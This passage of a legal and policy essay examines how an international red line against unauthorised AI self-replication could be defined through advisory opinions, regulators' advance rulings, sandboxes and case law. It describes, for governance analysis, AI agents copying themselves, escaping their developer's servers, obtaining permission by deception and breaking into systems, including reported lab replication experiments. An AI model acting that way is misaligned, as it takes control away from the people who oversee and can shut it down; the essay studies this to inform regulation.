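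The evidence was also much stronger. The judges relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries governments approve line by line, so few states could contest in court what they had already accepted. Le Moli (2026) writes in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* that the International Court of Justice also relied on the WHO's finding about climate change's threat to global health. AI has no comparable body of agreed facts. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its reports don't need line-by-line approval from governments.

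States and courts have started to use the climate opinions. In May 2026 the General Assembly called on all states to comply with the International Court of Justice's opinion, which it described as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights cited the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil exploration in the Arctic, although Norway won. It is too early to tell whether any government has changed its policy because of these opinions.

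### Proposals for an opinion on AI

As of December 2026, no UN body appears to have requested an advisory opinion on AI, and no government seems to have proposed a question for one. The nearest proposal is in an academic paper. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to act against potentially severe AI risks, even without conclusive evidence of how likely they are. It concedes that an international tribunal with the power to test this principle directly may be hard to find, so it suggests using human rights tribunals, which already hear complaints, to test how far states must address AI as a threat to human existence.

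Lawyers have also begun to discuss which existing rules apply. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), published on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, considers AI and the duty of states to respect each other's sovereignty. That duty would be an obvious first rule to consider if an AI system copied itself onto computers in another country.

### A question on the example clause

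The example clause is not law anywhere, so the General Assembly couldn't usefully ask what it means. It could ask what existing law requires, in two parts like the climate request, and add a part on definition:

> (a) What must a state do to prevent AI systems developed on its territory from replicating themselves on computers in other states without explicit human authorisation?
>
> (b) Does a system replicate itself if it passes its instructions and memory to another developer's model?
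>
> (c) What are the legal consequences for a state that fails in its duties under (a)?

| Part | What existing law could answer | What only a case could supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Duties | Whether the duty to prevent harm covers harm done through computer networks, and whether states must regulate private developers | Which safeguards the state could reasonably have required at the time |
| (b) Definition | Very little, unless a treaty uses the word "replicate" | Whether the second model carried on the first one's work, and whether anyone could have stopped it |
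| (c) Consequences | That the state must end the breach and repair the damage | Who caused which losses, and how much they cost |

The Court would probably give a useful answer to part (a). It has already held that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states, and that they must regulate companies that harm the climate. But it would also have to address an ongoing dispute. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that respect for sovereignty is not by itself a rule that forbids cyber operations, while many other governments think it is.

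The Court could also address authorisation. A state that signs a treaty because of another state's fraud can treat its consent as invalid, so judges might well reason that permission is also invalid if an AI system obtained it by deception. But they couldn't decide whether an old permission in a configuration file was "explicit" without reading the file and finding out what the engineer meant.

Part (b) would probably fail today. The Court said in 1996 that it "states the existing law and does not legislate", and no existing law defines self-replication. If states had adopted the clause as a treaty, the judges could interpret "replicate" in light of the treaty's purpose, and might well find that it covers this case.

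The Assembly could partly make up for the lack of facts by attaching hypothetical cases to its question. In one, a system copies its weights to a rented server abroad, and the developer finds out and shuts it down an hour later. The Court could then say whether, on those facts, the developer's state had done enough. States would argue over which cases to include, but no real accident would be at stake.

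A treaty could also specify who may request an advisory opinion. Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded a commission of small island states in 2021 under an agreement that let it request opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The commission requested one the following year, without needing a vote of the UN General Assembly.

### Objections

One objection is that an opinion on AI would come too early. The climate judges could draw on decades of treaties and science, while there is almost no binding international law on AI. The Court might find only that no rule applies, and a government could then treat the lack of a rule as permission, as Guillaume did in 1996. This is a strong reason not to ask whether self-replication is illegal "in any circumstance", but a weaker reason not to ask about due diligence, since that duty is old and doesn't depend on the technology.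 Opinions also take years, which is a reason not to wait. If the Assembly asked in January 2027 and the Court took as long as it did over climate change, it would answer in about May 2029.

A second objection is that the question is political and belongs with diplomats. When the Assembly voted on the climate request, the American delegate said that a judicial process might not help diplomacy, according to the UN's account. The United States had made a similar argument about disarmament. The Court doesn't treat political motives as a reason to refuse, and in 1980 it said that legal advice may be especially necessary when politics is prominent. It admitted in 1996 that it couldn't tell whether an opinion would help or harm negotiations. AI negotiators would face the same uncertainty, though there are currently few talks that an opinion could disrupt.

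A more serious problem is that the facts are not properly contested. In an ordinary case, each side has a strong interest in exposing the other's mistakes, but in advisory proceedings a state may skip the hearing and no one has to hand over documents. Judge Buergenthal voted against the Court's 2004 findings on Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank because he thought it lacked the necessary facts, according to a submission to the Court reprinted in JUSTICE, a journal for Jewish lawyers. The Court's test, from its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara, is whether it has enough information and evidence.

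States can correct each other's claims in written comments, and in 1995 judges questioned the participants. This works when the facts are public or many governments know them. But a few companies hold most of the facts about AI systems, and neither the United States nor China would have to ask them for information. The court could avoid most of this problem by limiting its opinion to legal duties and not addressing whether a particular safeguard works.

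Powerful states may also object to the procedure itself. Only states that accept the Court's jurisdiction can be sued there, but the Court can give an advisory opinion on any state's conduct. Crespi Reghizzi (2021) notes that lawyers still disagree about when a state's lack of consent should stop the Court from answering. Climate Skeptic's *The International Court of Justice Climate Liability Ruling Sets a Worrying Precedent* (2026), a hostile account of the climate opinion, reports that the British think tank Policy Exchange wants the UK to resist what it calls a "trend of abuse" of advisory powers. The United States made a similar but milder complaint when it accused WTO judges of giving unnecessary advisory opinions.

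An opinion has more effect than the usual reply suggests, which is that it only clarifies duties states already have and leaves them free to ignore it. In 2019 the Court advised that Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius was unlawful. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding. Two years later a chamber of the Law of the Sea Tribunal, in a boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, relied on the opinion to treat the islands as belonging to Mauritius. Britain was not a party to that case, so it had no chance to argue its side. A government with a large AI industry could expect other courts to use an opinion on self-replication in the same way, and would probably lobby hard against the request.

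## Asking a regulator before acting

In some fields, a company can ask the regulator that enforces a law whether the law allows what the company plans to do, though it can't request an advisory opinion from an international court. The regulator's answer, called an advance ruling, covers one applicant and one set of facts. The regulator therefore doesn't have to rule on every possible case, unlike the judges whom the General Assembly asked about nuclear weapons.

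### From application to answer

Customs duties depend on a product's category, and the categories are often older than the product. An importer might need to know, for instance, whether a smartwatch is a watch or a communication device. The European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)* describes how it can find out:

1. The importer applies to a national customs authority with a detailed description of the product, and samples if possible. It must be planning a real import or export.
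2. The authority assigns the product to a category and issues a written decision.
3. The importer cites the decision whenever it brings in the goods. Under Article 33 of the EU's customs code, *Decisions relating to binding information*, it must be able to prove that the goods match the description "in every respect".
4. If the application was inaccurate or incomplete, the authority annuls the decision from its first day.

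Two American agencies run similar schemes. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, issues private letter rulings on how it would tax a planned transaction. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, issue no-action letters, in which they state that they would not recommend enforcement if the applicant did what it described.

| | Private letter ruling | No-action letter | Binding tariff information |
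|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The IRS, towards the applicant | Formally nobody | Every EU customs authority, and the applicant |
| How long it lasts | Until the IRS revokes it or the law or facts change | Until the staff withdraw it | Normally three years |
| Whether others may rely on it | No | Sometimes, if their facts are substantially similar | No, but anyone can look it up |

The no-action letter is the weakest protection on paper, because the SEC's commissioners could still bring a case and an investor could still sue.

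A regulator that changes its mind must decide how to treat people who relied on its earlier answer. EU customs authorities revoke a decision if the Court of Justice or the World Customs Organization (WCO), an international body that maintains the common list of product categories, adopts a different interpretation. In the US, Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Revoking Investment Tax Credit Ruling on Accounting Method Changes* (2026) reports that the IRS withdrew a 2019 ruling on tax credits, but only going forward, because the taxpayer had relied on it. Under the procedure quoted in Ezel's *IRS revokes a 2019 investment-tax-credit ruling, but only going forward*, this is the usual outcome unless the facts have changed.

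### How private answers become public guidance

American law bars taxpayers from citing someone else's private letter ruling as precedent. But since 1976 the IRS has had to publish its rulings with the names removed, and tax lawyers read them closely. Under Treasury regulations, the rulings count among the authorities that can protect a taxpayer from a penalty. Someone who copies a plan that the IRS approved for a competitor may therefore owe the tax but avoid the penalty.

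EU tariff decisions have a similar indirect effect. In a 2005 case, the Court of Justice held that a national court need not follow a decision issued to another importer. But a country's highest court, if it disagrees with such a decision, must take particular care before concluding that the law is clear enough that it need not refer the question to the Court of Justice.

The SEC acknowledged in 1980 that many members of the public had come to rely on its staff's letters, and that lawyers and companies monitored them closely. Its online archive, *Division of Investment Management Staff No-Action and Interpretive Letters*, contains that division's letters since 1993 and a list of staff statements that the SEC has since modified or withdrawn.

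In the 1960s, shareholders who had received unregistered stock regularly asked the SEC whether they could legally sell it. An official study, ACUS's *SEC No Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act* (1970), found that most letters in the division concerned served more to clear individual sales than to interpret the law. In 1972 the SEC replaced much of this work with Rule 144, which set a two-year holding period and limits on how much a shareholder could sell. By then the SEC had years of experience with real questions, which negotiators of an AI treaty would lack.

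The study also shows the limits of such letters. If a regulator replies only that it would or wouldn't object, other companies learn the result but not the reason. A developer reading that a competitor's agent may start extra copies would have to guess which feature of the agent made this acceptable.

### Sandboxes in Europe and Texas

The nearest equivalent to an advance ruling in AI law is the regulatory sandbox, in which a developer tests a system under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to establish or join at least one. The developer and the regulator agree on a plan and, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, examine new legal questions together before the system goes on the market.

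Article 57 of the EU AI Act protects a sandbox participant from fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). If other regulators also took part and gave guidance, the participant is protected from fines under their laws too (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 57*). It must still compensate anyone its experiment harms. Authorities can also suspend the testing if they find a significant risk that nobody can mitigate (WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act*, 2024).

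The protection from fines has no exception for the prohibitions in Article 5. If an authority advised that a system fell outside a ban and a court later disagreed, the developer would apparently pay no fine for what it had done in the sandbox, when the fine could otherwise be as high as 7% of turnover. When the developer leaves the sandbox, it receives an exit report, which other authorities must consider favourably when they assess the system. But the report doesn't bind them, and the public can read it only if both the developer and the authority agree.

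Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, created a sandbox that lasts up to 36 months. The state can't punish participants for breaking rules the programme has waived, but the programme may not waive the Act's own bans, such as the ban on systems meant to incite people to harm themselves. This suits red lines better than a sandbox that can waive bans. A regulator can tell a developer that a ban doesn't cover its plan, but it should not be able to permit something the ban does cover.

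Few companies have used these schemes so far. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox under the AI Act, with 12 high-risk systems. Five countries were setting one up, four planned to, and 16 had not announced any plans. The deadline for setting one up has since moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm CMS, and the Commission's AI Office may now open a sandbox for the whole EU. In December 2025, Spain published guidelines for other companies based on its experience. No results from the Texas programme seem to be public yet.

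### What California's auditing laws protect

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI audits. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets up a public registry and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from checking whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. SB 813 lets a state agency designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". Neither law creates a certificate for developers or models.

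SB 813 gives developers little legal protection for undergoing an audit. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption before the bill passed.

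Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to list the deficiencies it found and any gaps in the evidence, so an injured person could use the report to show that the developer knew about a problem. An auditor is also not a regulator, so its opinion about what a state law means wouldn't stop the attorney general from suing.

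Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association opposed them because a California-specific regime could add to regulatory fragmentation. Nobody has used the laws yet. An executive order that Governor Newsom signed nine days after the laws gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for designating auditors.

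### An application on the example clause

Suppose that the EU enacted the example clause and let developers ask national regulators for binding answers. A company has an agent that checks contracts. When a customer gives it 4,000 of them, it starts 20 more copies of itself on the company's servers, gives each copy 200 contracts, and shuts the copies down when they finish. The company asks whether this is replication. To get a useful answer, it would have to disclose:

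- where the copies run, and whether the agent could start one anywhere else;
- who approved the copying, and whether they approved it for this task or for every task;
- how many copies the agent can start, and whether copies can start further copies;
- how long a copy can run, and who can stop it;
- every test in which the agent exceeded these limits or tried to.

The company would be least willing to disclose the failed tests, and the regulator would need them most. Under a rule like the one for tariffs, an application that left them out would make the answer void from the start. The regulator might then issue this invented ruling:

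> On the facts in the application, the agent does not replicate itself. This answer depends on four facts: (a) every copy runs on servers that the applicant controls; (b) no copy can start another; (c) an employee can stop all the copies within one minute; (d) each copy ends with its task. The applicant must apply again before changing any of these, and must repeat its tests whenever it updates the model. The answer expires after twelve months.

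In March the company switches to a faster model. The ruling still applies because the tests give the same results. If the agent had to match its description "in every respect", as imported goods must, the ruling would lapse even though nothing important had changed.

In June the company lets copies start further copies on large jobs. Fact (b) is no longer true, so it has to apply again.

In September the company installs a new model without changing any other setting. The new model is much better at bypassing network restrictions, and in one test it starts a copy on a customer's computer. The company still intends to keep every copy on its own servers, but fact (a) is no longer true. This could not happen with a smartwatch, which stays in its category until somebody redesigns it. Without the duty to repeat the tests, the company could have kept relying on the ruling in good faith.

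The regulator also has to answer quickly. If it took four months to answer and the company updated its model every two months, each answer would apply to a model two versions old.

### What regulators learn and what applicants leave out

Advance rulings produce early cases without anyone having to breach a red line, because a developer risks much less as the first applicant than as the first defendant and gains certainty about what is allowed. The regulator also sees designs and test results that it might otherwise learn about only after an accident. Unlike a court giving an advisory opinion, it can keep asking for facts until it has enough to decide.

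However, the applicant chooses the question. The company in the example asked about copies on its own servers, the easiest case, and didn't ask what would happen if its agent handed work to another company's model. The IRS limits this tactic by ordinarily refusing to rule on only part of a connected transaction. An AI regulator could similarly insist on seeing everything an agent can do during a task.

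Applicants can also keep some unfavourable answers out of the record. The IRS warns taxpayers before it issues an adverse ruling and lets them withdraw the request. Under an SEC regulation in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a company can ask for its letter to stay confidential for a time. If the staff refuse confidentiality, the company may withdraw the letter within 30 days, and the SEC then publishes neither the question nor an answer. The published record therefore probably overstates how often regulators would grant permission.

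Mistaken permissions are also hard to correct. A satisfied applicant won't appeal, and the people at risk may never hear about the ruling, so the errors that survive are more likely to be lenient ones, unlike with guidelines. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing every question with the confidential details removed, even if the applicant withdraws it, and letting outsiders object.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the same lawyers would meet the same officials many times a year, and the officials might adopt the companies' view of the ban. Article 57 increases this risk by requiring authorities to use their discretion in sandboxes "with the objective of supporting innovation". That objective may be sensible for a medical chatbot, but it is a strange one for deciding what a red line covers.

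Regulators also decline some requests, sometimes for lack of time. The IRS (2026) publishes a list of subjects it won't rule on, often because the answer depends too much on the facts. It also cut back its rulings on corporate reorganisations in 2024 and restored them only in 2026, according to Mondaq's *IRS Resumes Significant Issue Rulings for Corporate Reorganizations and Spin Offs*. In November 2025, after a long government shutdown, SEC staff announced that they would not answer most of that season's requests about shareholder proposals. An AI regulator would need much scarcer experts, and the questions it declined would probably be the hard ones, such as whether an agent had obtained its permission by deception.

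### Who could issue rulings internationally

No international body can currently give an AI developer a binding answer on whether a planned action would cross a red line, but trade law offers a possible model. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, requires members to give importers advance rulings on tariff categories. National authorities issue the rulings, the World Customs Organization (WCO) publishes opinions on disputed products, and EU countries revoke decisions that no longer match the WCO's interpretation. Under a similar AI treaty, each state's regulator could answer developers' questions and record the answers in a shared database. A technical committee could issue an opinion when two regulators disagree. Developers would then not have to show their test results to a committee that included officials from rival states.

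A ruling from one state would not protect a developer in another unless the treaty required it to. EU customs authorities honour each other's decisions, but importers can then look for the most generous authority, a practice known as "BTI (binding tariff information) shopping". The customs code forbids a second application for the same goods at another office, but importers can still choose a lenient office for their first. Marcelin warns that developers might choose among AI sandboxes in the same way.

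The EU can limit shopping for lenient regulators partly because the Commission can require a country to revoke a decision. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let a treaty body cancel rulings that their own regulators had given to domestic companies. They might accept a weaker arrangement, in which each regulator has to publish its rulings and explain in writing why it disagrees with the technical committee. Under that arrangement, a ruling would protect a developer only at home, and a company operating in thirty countries might need a separate ruling in each.

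## When the first breach cannot be undone

An advance ruling covers what a developer plans to do, and no developer plans to lose control of its system. If a red line against losing control were defined case by case, the first case would therefore normally be an accident. For some red lines, the first accident might leave nobody able to learn from it.

The organisers of the Global Call use this argument to press for early agreement. At the launch, its lead organiser, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, said that "the goal is not to react after a major incident occurs" (quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, warns that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". The OECD.AI post adds that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible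 loss of human control, presumably because nobody could then impose them.

### When waiting pays

Waiting for cases lets lawmakers write a better definition, because they can look at real conduct first. In the meantime the red line has only its general wording, and someone may commit a breach that a full definition would have prevented. Kaplow's model compares the costs of drafting and applying a text, but here the question is what happens during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile when

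> G > (p − q) × L

- G is what the better definition later saves by causing fewer errors.
- p is the chance of a serious breach during the wait, under the general wording.
- q is the chance of such a breach over the same period if negotiators write the full definition at the start.
- L is the loss from the breach.

Suppose that in one breach, chatbots pose as humans to defraud people, and in another, an AI system copies itself from computer to computer. Each does €100 million of damage a year. A court stops the chatbots after two years, but nobody can remove all the copies, so their damage continues forever. If people value each year's losses 2% less than those of the year before, the damage from the copies is equivalent to losing about €5 billion today.

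| Invented figures | Impersonation, stopped after two years | Replication that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from a better definition (G) | €40 million | €40 million |
| Chance of a breach under the general wording (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a breach under an early definition (q) | 4% | 4% |
| Loss from a breach (L) | €200 million | €5 billion |
| Expected cost of waiting | €12 million | €300 million |
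| Better choice | Wait | Define now |

The only difference between the two cases is whether someone can end the harm. For impersonation, an early definition would cost more than it saved even if it prevented every breach, since that would save only €20 million. For replication, it would save more than it cost if it cut the chance of a breach from 10% to just under 9.2%. The comparison also slightly overstates the value of waiting, because a better definition would be of little use once the copies had spread permanently.

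But if L is the end of humanity, almost any ban with the slightest chance of helping passes the test, including absurd ones. So anyone who relies on this argument needs some evidence that the breach is likely. For self-replication, the Global Call cites experts consulted for a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, whose median forecast was that AI systems could replicate and spread on the internet by 2027. That forecast is about what systems will be able to do and does not predict that one will escape.

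### Option value

Economists developed a more general version of this reasoning for environmental decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development, such as logging an ancient forest. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. An authority can log the forest now or leave it alone and decide again later, when it will know what logging is worth. An authority that ignores this future knowledge works out the average value of each choice and takes the higher. An authority that expects to learn works out the average of the best choices it will make once it knows. The option value is the difference:

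> option value = E[max(log, preserve)] − max(E[log], E[preserve])

E is the average over all possible outcomes. Suppose logging later will either gain €100 million or lose €60 million, with equal probability, and leaving the forest alone is worth nothing. Logging is worth €20 million on average, so an authority that ignores what it could learn by waiting will log. An authority that waits will log only in the good case, which is worth €50 million on average. The option value is the difference, €30 million, and Fisher shows that option value can never be negative.

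Logging at once is still right in this example if the authority would earn more than €30 million from the forest before it learned the answer. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action but does not rule it out.

The word "waiting" can mislead when lawyers borrow this model, because waiting in the forest means not logging, while in lawmaking it usually means leaving people free, or nearly free, to act. If a government can lift a ban more easily than it can repair a breach, then banning early, rather than waiting, keeps its options open.

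The same theory can also support delay. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a new law as an investment that lawmakers cannot recover if the law turns out badly, so uncertainty gives them a reason to wait. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) finds that waiting is worth more when a rule is more precise. Lawmakers who don't want to wait can write a vaguer rule instead. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sees narrow court rulings as another way to keep flexibility, at the expense of everyone who has to act without knowing the answer.

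Option value favours codifying a red line in advance only where a breach would be harder to reverse than the rule. The choice also depends on how quickly people learn and how quickly the danger develops. In a stylised climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action gains value if learning is slow and dangerous tipping points come quickly. International courts learn slowly, and AI developers can release several generations of models while judges prepare a single opinion.

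### What an early definition can get wrong

An early definition may prevent very little. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something that criminal law had long forbidden people to do, and nobody thought the word "hacking" was too vague. A definition guides developers, who can test their systems against it, but a system may still do what its developer tried to prevent, so q could be almost as high as p in the inequality.

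Supporters of red lines would answer that developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will comply. But the OECD.AI post acknowledges that the makers of today's language models "probably" cannot do this and would have to start over. The red line would then prevent breaches mainly by keeping many existing systems off the market, and a mistake in drawing it would cost far more than the €40 million in the example.

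Some of those losses would also be permanent. Sunstein points out that often every option involves irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may lead to more nuclear power, which has lasting dangers of its own, and companies can't recover what they spend on equipment that a regulation requires. If a badly drafted ban on AI help with biology delayed a vaccine by three years, the deaths it would have prevented in that time would be irreversible too.

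According to Fast Company (2025), the Global Call's organisers want narrow prohibitions on the most severe risks rather than a general halt to AI. Mistakes do less harm when bans are narrow, but narrow bans also leave more conduct outside the definition, so they prevent fewer breaches.

Another objection is that bans stop people from learning about AI's harms. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators discover harms only when people use AI, faster adoption will usually reveal them sooner. This is a good argument about job losses, where a government can change course. Economic Policy's online summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, acknowledges that the argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout.

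In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for the policy that does best in the worst case, when the regulator does not know what a developer might privately learn. That policy resembles a regulatory sandbox, with no extra tax on research up to a hard limit. A red line could serve as that limit, with case-by-case decisions below it.

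Choosing when to impose a strict limit is still difficult. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) draws on a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause in AI development can be worth more than an earlier one. If governments will accept only one strict limit before industry turns against the idea, they could waste it by imposing it too soon.

But a demand for more evidence can become an excuse not to act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that similar demands helped delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence about AI risks, which would make any wait more useful.

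### Which red lines can wait

Sunstein treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, because what usually matters in practice is how much it would cost to restore what was lost. For precedent, it also matters whether anyone can still use the lesson. Courts developed the law of homicide by judging killings that nobody could undo, and each judgment helped them deal with later ones. A permanent harm therefore makes case-by-case precedent unworkable only if it also removes the chance to prevent a repeat.

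On both tests, the Global Call's examples run roughly from the most to the least recoverable:

| Red line | What a first breach could make permanent | Could later decisions prevent a repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating humans | Some lost money and trust | Yes |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Years lost to wrongful refusals of benefits or jobs | Yes, unless the state has silenced its critics |
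| Child sexual abuse material | Images that keep circulating | Yes |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Deaths | Usually, unless the fighting escalates |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Deaths, stolen secrets | Usually |
| Mass manipulation | The result of an election | Doubtful if the winners control the courts |
| Help with biological weapons | Deaths, and instructions that nobody can withdraw | Only in part |
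| Delegating nuclear launch | Deaths on a scale that could destroy the states involved | Perhaps not |
| Systems that nobody can shut down | The loss of control itself | Perhaps not |

Self-replication could go almost anywhere in this order, because a single copy on a rented server disappears when the owner switches the machine off, while thousands of hidden copies might never disappear. Negotiators could split the example clause by fully defining now a ban on letting a system run where neither its developer nor any public authority can stop it, and leaving questions about recoverable copies, such as old standing permissions, to later decisions. The weakness of this split is that a developer may not know whether a copy is recoverable until it tries to delete it.

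*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that national practice is thinnest in the areas where the potential harm is most severe, which are also the areas where negotiators most need help. The bans these jurisdictions have mostly restrict how people use AI, while the international debate is largely about what AI systems can do.

### Substitutes for a real first case

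Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information people can get only by taking the risky step and information they can get in other ways. An oil company has to drill before it knows how much oil is under the seabed. But a government that wants to know whether a forest contains medicinal plants can send biologists without cutting anything down. They think the second situation is often the more relevant one, and that only evidence can settle which applies. For red lines, this means asking how much of what people would learn from a first breach they could learn without one.

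Laboratory demonstrations can show what is technically possible. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that AI agents built on two freely available models had created separate, working copies of themselves. The agent using Meta's model succeeded in 50% of its trials, and the one using Alibaba's succeeded in 90%. These experiments could help a drafter decide what counts as a working copy. But the researchers had told the agents to replicate, the machines already held the models' files, and nobody was trying to stop them. Under the example clause, the instruction might count as explicit human authorisation, in which case the experiment did not reproduce a breach.

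Experts can also decide hypothetical cases in advance. In 2017 a group of international lawyers, invited by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, published the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which applies existing law to a wide range of imagined cyber operations. The group concluded that a cyber operation can break international law by violating another state's sovereignty, which Britain disputes. The lawyers reasoned carefully, but they took part as individuals, so the exercise did not reproduce the resistance of a government defending its own cyber operations.

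The OECD.AI post suggests something similar for AI, a list of special cases that would clarify a vague definition. If governments decided the cases themselves and attached them to a treaty, they would have to reveal their disagreements before signing. They might then decide only the easy cases.

A simulated dispute tests the procedure as well as the wording. In late 2014 the organisation that is preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty staged an inspection in Jordan, near the Dead Sea. Inspectors spent weeks looking for signs of a secret nuclear test by a fictional country. They practised with real instruments on real terrain, but no government's reputation depended on what they found, so the exercise could not show whether a guilty state would obstruct the inspectors or whether its allies would accept the findings. An AI commission could hold similar exercises on whether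 a copied model "works", but it would learn more about its instruments than about how its members would behave in a real dispute.

Lesser harms are the only substitute that involves real victims and governments. Finke considers using them to judge when states could safely relax limits on AI development. He cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. So more than half of these cases involve people misusing AI, and they provide little evidence about a system that acts against everyone's wishes. A lawmaker starting from a nearly harmless case, such as the Medicare intrusion, could also easily miss the need for a ban.

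Finke also warns that having few incidents under strict limits is weak evidence that AI would be safe without them. An early ban that works will produce few cases, so states may have little basis for correcting it. Someone who wanted the limits to stay could also manipulate the record by causing incidents on purpose.

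## When several bodies interpret the same red line

A first case, real or simulated, settles less if several bodies can judge it. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto a server in another country. A national regulator, a criminal court and an international tribunal might all have to decide whether it had "replicated", and none of them would have to follow the others. International lawyers call this problem fragmentation. It has several causes:

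- Mandates overlap, because one act can break several laws that different bodies enforce.
- International courts have no hierarchy. States or UN bodies created each one separately, and it usually can't overrule the others.
- Bodies see different evidence. When Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide, the International Court of Justice had only edited copies of some Yugoslav defence records. The UN's war crimes tribunal, in the same city, had the full versions.
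- Parties choose a forum that suits them, or fit their claim to the only forum available. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Bosnia could sue only under the Genocide Convention, so the Court had no power to rule on war crimes that did not amount to genocide.

### Who answers for an armed group

A state is responsible for the acts of its officials, but only exceptionally for those of private people. The International Court of Justice had to decide where that limit lay in 1986, after Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and equipped. The Court held that this support was not enough, and that the United States would be responsible for the contras' crimes only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. But it did hold the United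 States responsible for attacks by other agents whom its officials had paid and directed, such as the mining of Nicaraguan ports.

In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) chose a different test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him applied only if the conflict was international. The Yugoslav army had formally left Bosnia in May 1992, so the appeal judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces that remained were acting for Yugoslavia. They found no test for this in the laws of war, so they turned to the law of state responsibility, which led them to the Nicaragua ruling.

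The ICTY (1999) found that ruling unpersuasive. It said that states should not escape responsibility by acting through private groups, and that other tribunals had required less control over military groups. The judges kept a strict test for individuals and unorganised groups, under which a state is responsible only if it gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. For an organised group with a chain of command, they required only "overall control" of the group.

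Suppose a state pays and arms a militia and helps plan its campaign, and the militia then kills prisoners without orders. The state is responsible under the ICTY's test, but under the older test it is responsible only if it directed the operation in which the prisoners died.

Bosnia relied on the ICTY's "overall control" test in its case over Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslims in 1995. The International Court of Justice (2007) refused to adopt it. The Court said that the ICTY, which tried only individuals, had not needed to rule on state responsibility, and that the test for whether a conflict is international could differ from the test for whether a state is responsible for a particular crime. It also said that overall control stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

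Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) explain in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* that the Court found that the massacre was not Serbia's own act, but that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. The choice of test may well have decided whether the massacre counted as Serbia's act, since the ICTY had found that Yugoslavia had overall control of Bosnian Serb forces in 1992.

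In a dissent published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007), the Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, preferred overall control where the state and the group shared a criminal purpose. Antonio Cassese, a judge in Tadić's appeal, objected in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* that the Court had not shown that its test rested on the practice of states and courts.

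The International Criminal Court has since used the overall control test to decide whether conflicts are international, while the International Court of Justice still uses the effective control test for state responsibility. The two tests can coexist because courts now mostly use them for different questions, but this division took more than twenty years to develop.

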